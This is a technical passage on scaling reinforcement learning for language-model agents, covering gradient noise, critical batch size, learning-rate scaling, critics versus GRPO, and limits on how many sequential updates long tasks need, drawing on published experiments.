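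Even without a staleness limit, the first batches of a run contain too many short episodes because the long ones haven't finished yet. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, therefore generate several batches' worth of episodes before the first update. They sort the waiting episodes by length and draw each batch from the whole range. They also keep a long episode whose beginning is stale if enough of its tokens are fresh, and exclude only the stale tokens from the update.

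With ten-minute updates and a limit of 8, that rule would remove the first 40 minutes of a two-hour episode. An eight-hour episode would keep only its last 80 minutes, if it passed the freshness test at all. The model would learn to finish long tasks but get little direct training in planning them.

The system in *VenusRL* (2026) deliberately runs short episodes first. The paper argues that long ones still get their turn, because only a limited number of episodes can be outstanding and the short ones soon finish. The system also moves an episode to the front of the line when it reaches the last policy version at which the trainer would accept it. This is a good way to limit delays from waiting for a chip, but an eight-hour episode takes eight hours even at top priority, so it will still miss a limit that allows less.

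A developer could give both kinds of task equal weight by putting 128 ten-minute episodes and 128 eight-hour episodes in every batch. With an update every ten minutes, the quick tasks would need 128 slots and the slow ones 6,144, and the slow episodes would arrive with a lag of 48 updates. With an update every two hours, the slow tasks would need 512 slots and their lag would fall to 4 updates, but the quick tasks would get a twelfth as many updates.

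## Using larger batches in place of more updates

When long episodes leave time for only a few updates, a developer can use larger batches to make each update more effective. How much this helps depends on how noisy the gradient estimate is. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest, and the trainer can only estimate it from the episodes it has.

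An agent may pass its tests despite a bad early decision, and the update then reinforces that decision along with the good ones. Averaging gradients over many episodes cancels much of this noise. If one episode's gradient has variance V around the true gradient, the average over B independent episodes has variance V/B. The typical error therefore shrinks as 1/√B, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

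### From gradient noise to a critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what a smaller error is worth. If the optimizer moves the weights by a step of size ε along the estimated gradient, performance improves on average by about

ε × a − ½ × ε² × (b + n/B)

Here a is the squared length of the true gradient, b measures how sharply performance curves along it, and n measures the noise of one episode, weighted by the curvature in each direction. A longer step gains more from the first term but loses more to overshooting and to random movement. The best compromise is

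best ε = a ÷ (b + n/B)

which improves performance by ½a² ÷ (b + n/B). With an unlimited batch, the improvement would be ½a²/b. The ratio n/b is called the gradient noise scale, and at a batch of exactly that size the best step is half as long as the ideal one and achieves half as much.

If each update achieves half as much, the run needs twice as many. Averaged over a whole run, this gives

updates(B) = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch / B)

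Multiplying by B gives the matching formula for the episodes used:

episodes(B) = minimum episodes × (1 + B / critical batch)

The minimum number of episodes is the minimum number of updates times the critical batch. In theory, the critical batch equals the noise scale.

Suppose a model could reach its target in 100 updates with batches of unlimited size, and the critical batch size is 1,000 episodes. It would then need at least 100,000 episodes to reach the target.

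| Batch size | Multiple of the critical batch | Updates | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 300 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 125 | 500,000 |
| 16,000 | 16 | 106 | 1,700,000 |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 500 saves 800 updates and requires 50 extra episodes per update saved. Raising it from 1,000 to 4,000 saves 75 updates and requires 4,000 extra episodes for each. The increase in the last row saves about 19 more updates at 64,000 extra episodes each, and no batch size brings the run below 100 updates.

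The derivation considers one step at a time and assumes an ideal step size, and McCandlish and colleagues concede that many of its assumptions are unfounded. They tested it on image, text and game-playing tasks, and training runs mostly followed the predicted curve. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images to millions of game observations, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. For the hardest task, the full five-against-five version of Dota 2, tracing the curve was impractical, so they report only the measured noise scale of at least 10 million observations. Each observation is a single moment of play, so this figure doesn't translate into a number of episodes.

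The noise scale is a poor guide to the critical batch size when pre-training language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch directly. It continued training saved versions of two models for two billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss kept up with that of the smaller ones. The noise scale was too low by orders of magnitude. This is especially striking because the paper's stricter definition should give a smaller critical batch. It allows almost no loss of data efficiency, whereas a run at McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch uses twice the minimum data. The shape of the curve is therefore more trustworthy than a critical batch calculated from noise alone.

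### Why the learning rate grows with the square root

A larger batch saves updates only if the optimizer takes larger steps. Most developers of language models use Adam or a close variant, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. While noise dominates, a batch four times as large produces gradients about half as big. Adam then divides by about half as much, so the step is as long as before, but the useful part of it is twice as large. Four times as many episodes should bring four times the progress, so the step also has to be twice as long. This gives the square-root rule:

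learning rate(B) = learning rate(B₀) × √(B / B₀)

Plain gradient descent doesn't rescale its steps, so its learning rate would have to grow in proportion to the batch size B. Whether or not the optimizer rescales its steps, the learning rate should stop growing once noise no longer dominates the gradient estimate.

Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size is an approximation. McCandlish and colleagues measured exponents between 0.5 and 1 for Adam and a similar optimizer before the best learning rate levelled off. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI chose an exponent of 0.53 after repeated pre-training runs, because it made the loss curve bend less each time the batch grew. When the batch doubles, this gives a learning rate only 2% higher than the square root does. The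 critical batch size also depends on the optimizer. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found a much larger one for Adam than for gradient descent with momentum.

Larger batches also help with staleness, even though they call for a higher learning rate. With a fixed number of episodes in progress, quadrupling the batch size cuts the lag to a quarter and doubles the learning rate, so the product of the two falls by half. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this product determined whether runs collapsed.

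### The Tencent experiments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the trade-off at Tencent on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, after removing those that the model always or never solved. The model made 8 attempts at each problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. Batches ranged from 64 to 4,096 problems. The learning rate was one millionth at 128 problems and scaled with the square root of the batch size. All runs used the same hardware, made one update per batch, and kept generating attempts during updates.

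The target was a score of 77% on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts per question.

| Problems × attempts | Episodes per update | Learning rate, millionths | Updates to target | Episodes used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 8 | 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.56 |
| 128 × 8 | 1,024 | 1 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.90 |
| 256 × 8 | 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.54 |
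| 512 × 8 | 4,096 | 2 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.77 |
| 1,024 × 8 | 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.42 |
| 2,048 × 8 | 16,384 | 4 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.68 |
| 4,096 × 8 | 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.00 |
| 256 × 8, learning rate not scaled | 2,048 | 1 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.93 |

As the batch grew from 1,024 to 8,192 episodes per update, the number of updates needed to reach the target score fell in proportion, to an eighth, so the total number of episodes stayed the same. The next fourfold increase cut the updates from 15 to 6 but used 1.6 times as many episodes. The earlier totals match exactly partly because the team tested the model only at intervals. Scores at the recorded points range from 76.7%, just short of the target, to 79.6%, so the true totals needed to reach the target must differ somewhat.

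The last row shows the effect of enlarging the batch without adjusting the learning rate. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 should have cut the number of updates from 120 to about 60. With the old learning rate, training took 100 updates and used 67% more episodes and 42% more time than with the smaller batch.

Li and colleagues define the critical batch as the smallest one that needs at most twice as many updates as the tested batch that needed the fewest. They don't report it for these runs, but by that definition it is 16,384 episodes. Fitting McCandlish and colleagues' formula to the runs with 15 and 6 updates instead gives a critical batch of 32,768 episodes and a minimum of 3 updates. The fitted curve is roughly right across the table. It predicts 99 updates at a batch of 1,024, where the run took 120, and 9 at 16,384, where the run took 12. The minimum of 3 is an extrapolation,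 and a single update that made a third of all the progress might well ruin the model.

In this case, the noise scale estimated from the gradients is close to the critical batch size. If noise dominates, doubling the batch should multiply the length of the measured gradient by 0.707, and the lengths stayed close to that rule up to 8,192 episodes. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 episodes reduced the length only to 0.823 of its previous value. A fixed true gradient plus noise of variance V/B, where B is the batch size, gives this ratio if the noise scale is about 30,000 episodes.

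It doesn't seem to matter much whether a batch contains more problems or more attempts at each. Runs with 128 problems and 8 attempts at each learned at about the same rate per episode as runs with 64 problems and 16 attempts at each. The team tested only 8 and 16 attempts per problem.

### Fixed hardware and spare hardware

The hours in the table fell by only 29% while the number of updates fell by a factor of eight, because the same GPUs had to generate the same number of answers in total. An update took about 6 minutes with a batch of 1,024 episodes and 34 minutes with 8,192. The larger batch saved time only by sharing each read of the model's weights among more answers. Doubling the batch from 1,024 made collecting answers take 1.53 times as long, but it about doubled the time to compute an update, from 101 to 209 seconds.

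Li and colleagues sum this up in a rule: a larger batch reaches the target sooner only if

gain in episodes per hour > increase in episodes needed

With a batch of 8,192 episodes, the system processed 1.41 times as many episodes per hour as with a batch of 1,024 and needed no more episodes in total. With a batch of 32,768, it processed 1.36 times as many per hour but needed 1.6 times as many in total, so the run took longer.

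The same rule instead favors the larger batch if a developer can add machines as the batch grows. If 32 times the hardware runs 32 times as many episodes per hour, the gain far exceeds the factor of 1.6 needed to justify the larger batch. The developer would then prefer 6 updates to 15 and pay for the extra episodes. When episodes last hours, each update avoided can save hours, so it can make sense to go well past the critical batch.

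Larger batches also need less total movement of the weights. The learning rates of all updates sum to 120 millionths in the run with 1,024 episodes per update and 42 millionths in the run with 8,192. If staleness limits this sum, as the collapse laws imply, larger batches allow more learning within the same limit.

The team repeated the test with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, which trains a second model alongside the policy. The policy was one of Tencent's own models, with 3 billion parameters active per token, and it made one attempt at each of 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Learning per episode was about the same for batches from 256 to 2,048 but differed at 4,096, so the useful range ended sooner than with GRPO. A batch of 1,024 took 68 seconds to collect and a batch of 256 took 39, so the larger batch produced 2.29 times as many answers per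 second. The second model's gradients barely shrank as the batch grew, so its critical batch may differ from the policy's. The GRPO runs used a different policy and different problems, so the comparison doesn't show that PPO itself lowers the limit.

### Rare success, harder tasks and later training

A toy case shows why rare success calls for large batches. Suppose a policy makes a single choice, which earns a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and training compares each reward with the average. The noise scale is then

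(1 − p)²/p + p²/(1 − p) − 1

This noise term is zero at a success rate of 50%, because successes and failures move the policy in the same direction by the same amount. It is 7 at 10%, 97 at 1%, and 997 at 0.1%, or roughly 1/p when the success rate p is small. At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no successes 37% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so the noise also rises when the model nearly always succeeds and only the rare failures are informative.

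A real model makes thousands of choices that don't affect the outcome, and these add noise to the gradient at any success rate. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) reports that, at the same batch size, gradients from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards have a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than those from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from written solutions.

Developers can reduce the noise by choosing which tasks to train on. In the Tencent runs, the system favored problems that the model solved about half the time and dropped groups in which every episode had the same reward. The table counts only the episodes that passed this filter. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of 8 episodes contain a success, so a developer would have to run about 13,000 episodes to collect 1,024 that pass the filter.

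More varied tasks also raise the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues found more gradient noise in the five-against-five version of Dota 2 than in a one-against-one version played on part of the map, and they suspect the greater diversity of situations is the cause. Pong needed smaller batches than the other Atari games. Larger models had noisier gradients mainly because they had learned more, so model size itself seems to matter little.

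The critical batch usually changes during a run. In McCandlish and colleagues' tests it typically grew tenfold or more, because the true gradient shrinks as a model approaches its best performance while the noise stays about the same. Merrill and colleagues found that it started near zero in pre-training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. They therefore began a run with batches of 1,024 and doubled them twice. This took 43% fewer updates than a constant batch of 1,024 and ended with slightly lower loss. A constant batch of 4,096 took 75% fewer updates and ended with a loss of 2.551 instead of 2.549, a difference that a developer short of serial time might accept.

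*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) argues for increasing the batch size during reinforcement learning too, because the policy changes less as training goes on and its data comes to resemble a fixed dataset. It notes that developers still use far smaller batches in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. But starting with small batches may be a bad idea for hard agent tasks. If the agent succeeds only once in a thousand attempts at first, the noise is worst at the beginning and falls as the success rate rises toward one half.

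### Episode length

Longer episodes make the gradient noisier because one reward at the end has to account for everything the agent did. Each step adds a random contribution to the gradient, and the reward multiplies the sum of them all. The contributions average to zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this to show that, for rewards between 0 and 1,

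noise scale ≤ C × H / (squared length of the true gradient) − 1

where H is the number of steps and C bounds the average squared contribution of one step. If the true gradient stays the same size, the bound grows in proportion to episode length. It applies to the simplest form of policy gradient, not exactly to GRPO.

They then measured GRPO's noise scale on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure called HalfCheetah run.

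| Steps per episode | Pendulum, noise scale | HalfCheetah, noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Lengthening episodes from 5 steps to 200 raised the noise scale 41-fold in one task and 28-fold in the other. But going from 25 steps to 200 multiplied it by only 1.2 and 2.1, respectively, partly because the true gradient grew as well. An agent that takes 400 steps instead of 40 may therefore need a larger batch, though perhaps not ten times larger.

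A higher critical batch requires either more time or more compute. If longer episodes raise the critical batch from 1,000 to 10,000 in the earlier example, where the minimum is 100 updates, a run with batches of 1,000 would need 1,100 updates instead of 200. Batches of 10,000 would bring the number back to 200, but the run would use ten times as many episodes as the original 200-update run, and each episode would be longer and take more compute.

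### How a critic changes the batch needed

Judging an agent's steps separately can reduce noise without more episodes. This can be done with a critic, or learned value function, which is a model that predicts the final reward from the situation partway through an episode. If the prediction rises after a step, the step gets credit, whatever happens later. PPO uses a critic, whereas GRPO gives every step in an episode the same credit.

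The critic's predictions contain errors, and these don't average out in a larger batch. Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off by how closely an estimated gradient points along the true one:

expected agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

An agreement of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction. The noise scale ν sets how large a batch the method needs, and c is the agreement it would reach with an unlimited batch. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. At a batch of 1,000, the agreement is 0.45 for GRPO and 0.64 for PPO. At 100,000, it is 0.98 for GRPO and 0.90 for PPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at a batch of about 11,800. If both noise scales were ten times higher, it would overtake at about 118,000.

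Wei and colleagues tested PPO with three levels of reliance on its critic, giving the actual reward a weight of almost zero, 14% or 51% in judging the first step of a long episode. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO did at least as well as PPO on the control tasks.

| Task and steps per episode | Heavy reliance on the critic | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
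| Pendulum, 25 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 4,096 | tie from 16,384 | PPO ahead throughout |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | tie from 256 | PPO ahead throughout | PPO ahead throughout |

Longer episodes moved the crossover to larger batches or removed it, except on HalfCheetah at 200 steps with heavy reliance on the critic. In that case, the critic's errors had probably eliminated PPO's advantage.

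The experiments also covered language models, including a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that carried out tasks in a command-line terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context. Every run made 200 updates, so the comparison shows the effect of a larger batch alone. The scores are averages over two benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 18.0%.

| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, moderate reliance | PPO, light reliance |
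|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

With the number of updates fixed at 200, increasing the batch size 16-fold improved GRPO's results by almost ten points. At batch sizes below 2,048 episodes, PPO's critic helped about as much as quadrupling the batch size. PPO with 128 episodes per batch matched GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, not counting about 50 GPU-hours to pre-train the critic. At 2,048 episodes per batch, GRPO matched PPO and used 18–29% less compute.

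On single-answer mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO caught up with lightly and moderately critic-reliant PPO at batches of 256 and 1,024. With the terminal agents, it caught up at 2,048. This fits the idea that longer episodes need larger batches, but the two settings also differ in model and subject. The terminal experiment had only one training run per setting, and its critics had access to the grading tests and the desired end state, while the agent did not.

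Wei and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate at one millionth for every batch size in their language-model experiments. In the Tencent control, failing to scale the learning rate with batch size lost much of the benefit of a larger batch, so Wei and colleagues may have underestimated the gains at 2,048 episodes. This would affect both methods, though perhaps not equally.

For long tasks, a critic can remove the wait for the rest of a group and also allow smaller batches, which need fewer machines at once. It is most useful to a developer who can run a few hundred episodes at a time and least useful to one who can run many thousands.

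### Choosing a batch for eight-hour episodes

None of these experiments used hours-long episodes. The Tencent runs trained on single answers to mathematics problems, and the terminal agents could spend at most two minutes on each command. For a model learning to build software over eight hours, the critical batch could be well above 30,000 episodes, because success is rarer and each reward covers more steps. It could also be well below 30,000 if the tasks are carefully chosen and a critic scores individual steps.

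If C episodes of equal length are always in progress, a system makes C/B updates in the time one episode takes. Each update achieves B / (B + critical batch) as much as one with an unlimited batch. Multiplying the two gives

progress per episode length = C / (B + critical batch)

measured in the equivalent of updates with an unlimited batch. This assumes that stale episodes teach as much as fresh ones. The table applies it to the earlier example of 49,152 eight-hour episodes in progress.

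| Batch size | Lag in updates | Progress per 8 hours, critical batch 32,768 | Progress per 8 hours, critical batch 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48 | 1.45 | 24 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 1.33 | 9.6 |
| 8,192 | 6 | 1.20 | 5.3 |
| 16,384 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| 49,152 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

If the critical batch is as large as in the Tencent runs, the developer has little reason to accept very stale data, because increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192 cuts the lag to an eighth and keeps 83% of the progress. If the critical batch is only 1,024, the same increase loses more than three quarters of the progress, and methods that tolerate a lag of 48 become very valuable.

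In a synchronous run, the batch size equals the number of episodes in progress, C, so each round makes C / (C + critical batch size) of the progress it would make with an unlimited batch. With a critical batch size of 32,768, running 49,152 episodes at once achieves 60% of that progress. Doubling the number of machines would raise this to 75%, and adding more would bring it closer to 100% but never above it.

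## How many sequential updates learning needs

Even with unlimited machines, a run needs some minimum number of updates. The critical batch formula includes this minimum, but a developer can find its value only by training. In a fit to the Tencent runs, the minimum was 3 updates for one mathematics target, but an agent learning eight-hour tasks may need far more.

### Updates in published runs

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the longest openly reported runs. With the paper's ScaleRL method, an 8-billion-parameter model received 7,400 updates in 100,000 GPU-hours, and the larger Llama 4 Scout received 7,100. Both models learned from single answers to mathematics problems.

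Reported agent runs from 2026 are much shorter. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes coding agents trained for 200 steps, with 256 episodes per step. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), an agent's average reward on science and mathematics questions rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 in 60 steps. The largest Alibaba model received 48 updates, and Wang and colleagues stopped after 24 when they timed a smaller model on software and terminal tasks.

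| Run | Updates or training steps | Days at one every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 7,400 | 2,467 |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 7,100 | 2,367 |
| *Li²SAO*, coding agent | 200 | 67 |
| *ProRL Agent*, science questions | 60 | 20 |
| Alibaba, 2.4-trillion-parameter model | 48 | 16 |

The last column assumes a synchronous run with one update per round. Training on data from older versions of the model shortens these times. Khatri and colleagues tried several limits on how many updates old the data could be and found that 8 worked best. With a lag of 8 updates, 7,400 updates on eight-hour episodes would take 308 days instead of nearly seven years.

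But the number of updates in a run isn't the number it needed. Khatri and colleagues found that reward follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the total gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_half / C)^b)

Here C is the compute used so far, C_half is the compute needed for half of the model's eventual gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If the batch size stays fixed, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Reaching 90% of the gain then takes nine times as many updates as reaching 50% if b is 1, and three times as many if b is 2. A long run may therefore spend most of its updates on a small part of the gain. The Tencent model needed anywhere from 6 to 200 updates to reach the same score, depending on batch size.

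The short agent runs are also a poor guide to the minimum number of updates. The Alibaba model could already build much of the software in the test before this training began, and it gained six points, so we can't infer from its run how many updates it would need to gain thirty.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of episodes among problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates. They trained on an easy set of problems, which the base model solved 30–60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most 6% of the time. Batches had 32 to 1,024 problems, with 8 to 2,048 attempts at each.

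On the easy set, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget up to 512, and going up to 2,048 gave no further benefit for the same compute. On the hard set, the best number stopped rising sooner, and runs with 512 attempts ended with lower scores. Most of the extra attempts went to problems the model still couldn't solve, so it was better to make more updates with fewer attempts in each. This suggests that parallel work may not be a good replacement for sequential updates on difficult agent tasks.

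On the easy set, varying the number of problems per batch changed the reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. On the hard set the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1% respectively. Agents are already trained with large groups of attempts per task. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), software-repair agents made 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per batch, with up to 200 turns per attempt.

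These experiments held compute fixed rather than time, so a developer with spare machines might still want the extra attempts. For a developer who can make only a few updates with a given batch size, Cheng and colleagues recommend covering more problems with fewer attempts at each. That approach worked consistently only on the easy set.

They also give a simple theory for a model learning a single problem. After t updates with n attempts in each, the gap between the model's reward and the best possible reward is at most about

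A/(n × t) + B/t

This is the same critical batch formula, with a critical batch of A/B. More attempts can reduce the first term but not the second, which only more updates can reduce.

This theory implies that a developer with a fixed number of episodes should always make as many updates as possible, but in the experiments, fewer updates worked better at large budgets. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. After training with 8 attempts per problem, the model almost never solved some of the easy problems, while training with 128 attempts spread the improvement more evenly.

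### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger trade of fewer updates for more attempts per update. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 rounds of training on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. One version continued with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per round, and the other switched to 512 attempts at each of 128 problems. The learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. The last row of the table gives the result of a longer run, from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

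| Attempts per problem | Extra rounds | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 512 | 419 | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

With 512 attempts, the model did better after a fifth as many rounds. Both versions made the same number of updates per round, so it also needed only a fifth as many updates. The total number of answers was similar, at 11.2 million compared with 10.4 million. The run took less time on the same 64 GPUs because generating many answers to one problem is efficient, and because 62% of the answers were useful for training, compared with 41%.

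Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare success. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 512 attempts has a 40% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16. Liu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified single update, that the update can lower the probability of good choices missing from the sample, and that this risk shrinks as the sample grows.

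However, the version with 512 attempts was only 0.33 percentage points more accurate after equal training time, measured across more than 10,000 test problems. On some benchmarks, neither version made steady progress, and Liu and colleagues suspect that even 512 attempts are too few for the hardest problems. They tested only two group sizes, and the version with larger groups also used batches eight times as large. Since both versions started from a model already trained for 3,000 rounds, the experiment can't show whether larger groups would have made those rounds unnecessary.

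### Skills that depend on earlier skills

A larger batch shows more accurately what the current policy can do, but it helps much less with skills that the policy can learn only after it has learned others. For example, an agent that can't get a program to compile will never see the errors that appear when the program runs, so it can't practise fixing them.

Suppose a task has 12 stages that the agent must complete in order. At a stage it hasn't learned yet, it finds the right approach by luck 1% of the time. Suppose also, very generously, that the grader gives credit for each completed stage and that a single success teaches the agent to complete that stage every time.

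With 100 episodes per round, about one episode completes stage 1. Only one episode in 10,000 completes both stages 1 and 2 by luck, so the agent learns just stage 1 from the first round. In the second round, every episode reaches stage 2, and about one completes it. The agent needs about 12 rounds to learn the whole task. Making more updates from the first round's episodes wouldn't help, because none of them completes stage 2.

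A larger batch can reach further by luck, but s stages in a row take about 100^s episodes:

| Episodes per round | New stages found per round | Rounds to learn 12 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 million | 3 | 4 |
| 100 million | 4 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 12 | 1 |

The developer has to square the batch size to halve the number of rounds. Going from 12 rounds to 6 is practical, but going from 6 to 3 takes 10,000 times as many episodes per round.

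A real agent won't learn a stage from one success. If it needs 20 rounds of eight-hour episodes for each of the 12 stages, the task takes 240 rounds, or 80 days, compared with four days at one round per stage. If the grader gives credit only for finishing all 12 stages, the agent will almost certainly never earn a reward.

The number of updates needed depends heavily on what the agent can do at the start. If it gets through each stage 80% of the time, about 7% of its first episodes complete all 12 stages, and a batch of 1,000 episodes contains examples of everything it has to learn. Pre-training and earlier practice on shorter tasks probably put many agents in this position, which would help explain how they improve in a few dozen updates. A developer can also save the state of the environment at the start of each stage and train on all the stages at once, as separate short tasks. To produce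 those saved states, a person or a stronger model has to complete the earlier stages.

### Limits from theory

Theorists have proved limits with much the same form as the one in this example. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, were interested in fields such as health care, where replacing a policy is slow but collecting data with the current one is quick. They count deployments, meaning rounds in which a fixed policy collects a large batch of episodes. In their setting, a list of d features describes each possible action and determines, by a linear formula, its reward and what happens next. For episodes of H steps and batches of N episodes, they prove that some tasks require

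number of deployments ≥ constant × H / log_d(N × H)

with the logarithm rounded up. With 10 features, 100 steps and a million episodes per batch, this comes to 12.5 times the constant. An agent that doesn't yet know how to get through one part of the task can collect little useful data about later parts, so each deployment extends its knowledge by only a few steps. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to H, so the limit is close to the best possible.

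*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) proves a similar limit for small tasks in which the learner treats every situation separately. The number of batches must grow with H divided by the logarithm of the total number of episodes. Tasks with only one step need far fewer batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method for choosing repeatedly among several options with uncertain rewards. It does about as well as learning after every trial, using a number of batches proportional only to the logarithm of the number of trials. The need for many batches therefore comes mainly from having many steps, not from noise in the rewards.

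Other results count how often the policy changes. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) considers a task with H steps, S situations and A actions. If a learner makes at most H × S × A / 2 changes, in the worst case it keeps losing reward at a steady rate however long it trains. With 10 steps, 100 situations and 10 actions, that limit is 5,000 changes. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that needs only slightly more than H × S × A changes. The extra factor is the logarithm of the logarithm of the run's length, which barely grows.

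This last formula doesn't give a useful estimate for language models. The situations would be all the texts the model might face and the actions all the tokens it might write, so the formula would give more changes than any run could make, yet the Alibaba model improved in 48 updates. The proofs concern a learner that starts with no knowledge and faces the worst possible task, whereas one update to a language model can improve its behavior in many related situations.

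The limit on deployments is more relevant, but H shouldn't be read as the number of tool calls. An agent may make 400 calls but have only three skills to learn in sequence. Huang and colleagues also note that the limit can fall if episodes start from a wide enough range of situations, as with the saved states above. The logarithm probably does carry over, so where an agent must learn skills in sequence, ten times as many machines will save only a small fraction of the rounds.

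A longer task could then need more rounds as well as longer ones. If a task takes twice as long and has twice as many skills that must be learned one after another, it needs about twice as many rounds and each round takes twice as long, so total serial time roughly quadruples. If the longer task only uses the same skills more often, the number of rounds needn't rise.

### Learning more from each round

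These limits apply to rounds of fresh data, and a learner can make many updates between rounds. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) tested a method that does this on four simulated robots learning to move. Standard methods change the data-collecting policy hundreds to millions of times. Theirs needed only 5 to 10 deployments, collecting 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience in each.

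After each deployment, the system trains several neural networks to predict how the robot's body will respond to an action. It then starts from a copy of the policy that collected the data and improves it in imagined episodes, where the networks replace the simulator. Each update can change the policy only slightly, because a policy that moves too far from the data reaches situations the networks predict badly. Other methods often made hardly any progress when Matsushima and colleagues restricted them to the same few deployments.

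A similar system for language-model agents would need to predict what a compiler or a test suite will return. If it could do this faster than the real tools, the agent could make many updates while waiting for the next batch of real episodes. But the robots' tasks were far simpler than software development, and the method assumes that the learner can calculate the reward for any situation. The system also could not reliably predict a stage of the task that no episode has reached, so the problem of skills that depend on one another would remain.

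### Serial computation within an episode

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make a similar-sounding argument in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, but about the computation behind a decision. They call a problem parallel if a network of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly with the problem's size, and inherently serial otherwise. They hypothesize that many important problems in reasoning and decision-making are inherently serial, so that more parallel computing alone won't solve them.

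The proof of this for some decision problems uses an artificial game. The agent sees a logic circuit, with its inputs filled in, and a simple chain of gates. It must choose one of the two and then pick gates from it. The reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picks, or zero if any gate it picks outputs 0. To choose well between the circuit and the chain, the agent has to know roughly how deep the circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1 is.

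If a parallel algorithm always chose nearly as well as possible, one could estimate the depth by running the algorithm on the same circuit against chains of many different lengths at once and finding the length at which its choice changes. But complexity theorists have shown that even estimating this depth roughly is inherently serial if any efficiently solvable problem is, and most of them believe that some are. If they are right, every parallel algorithm must do very badly in at least some versions of the game.

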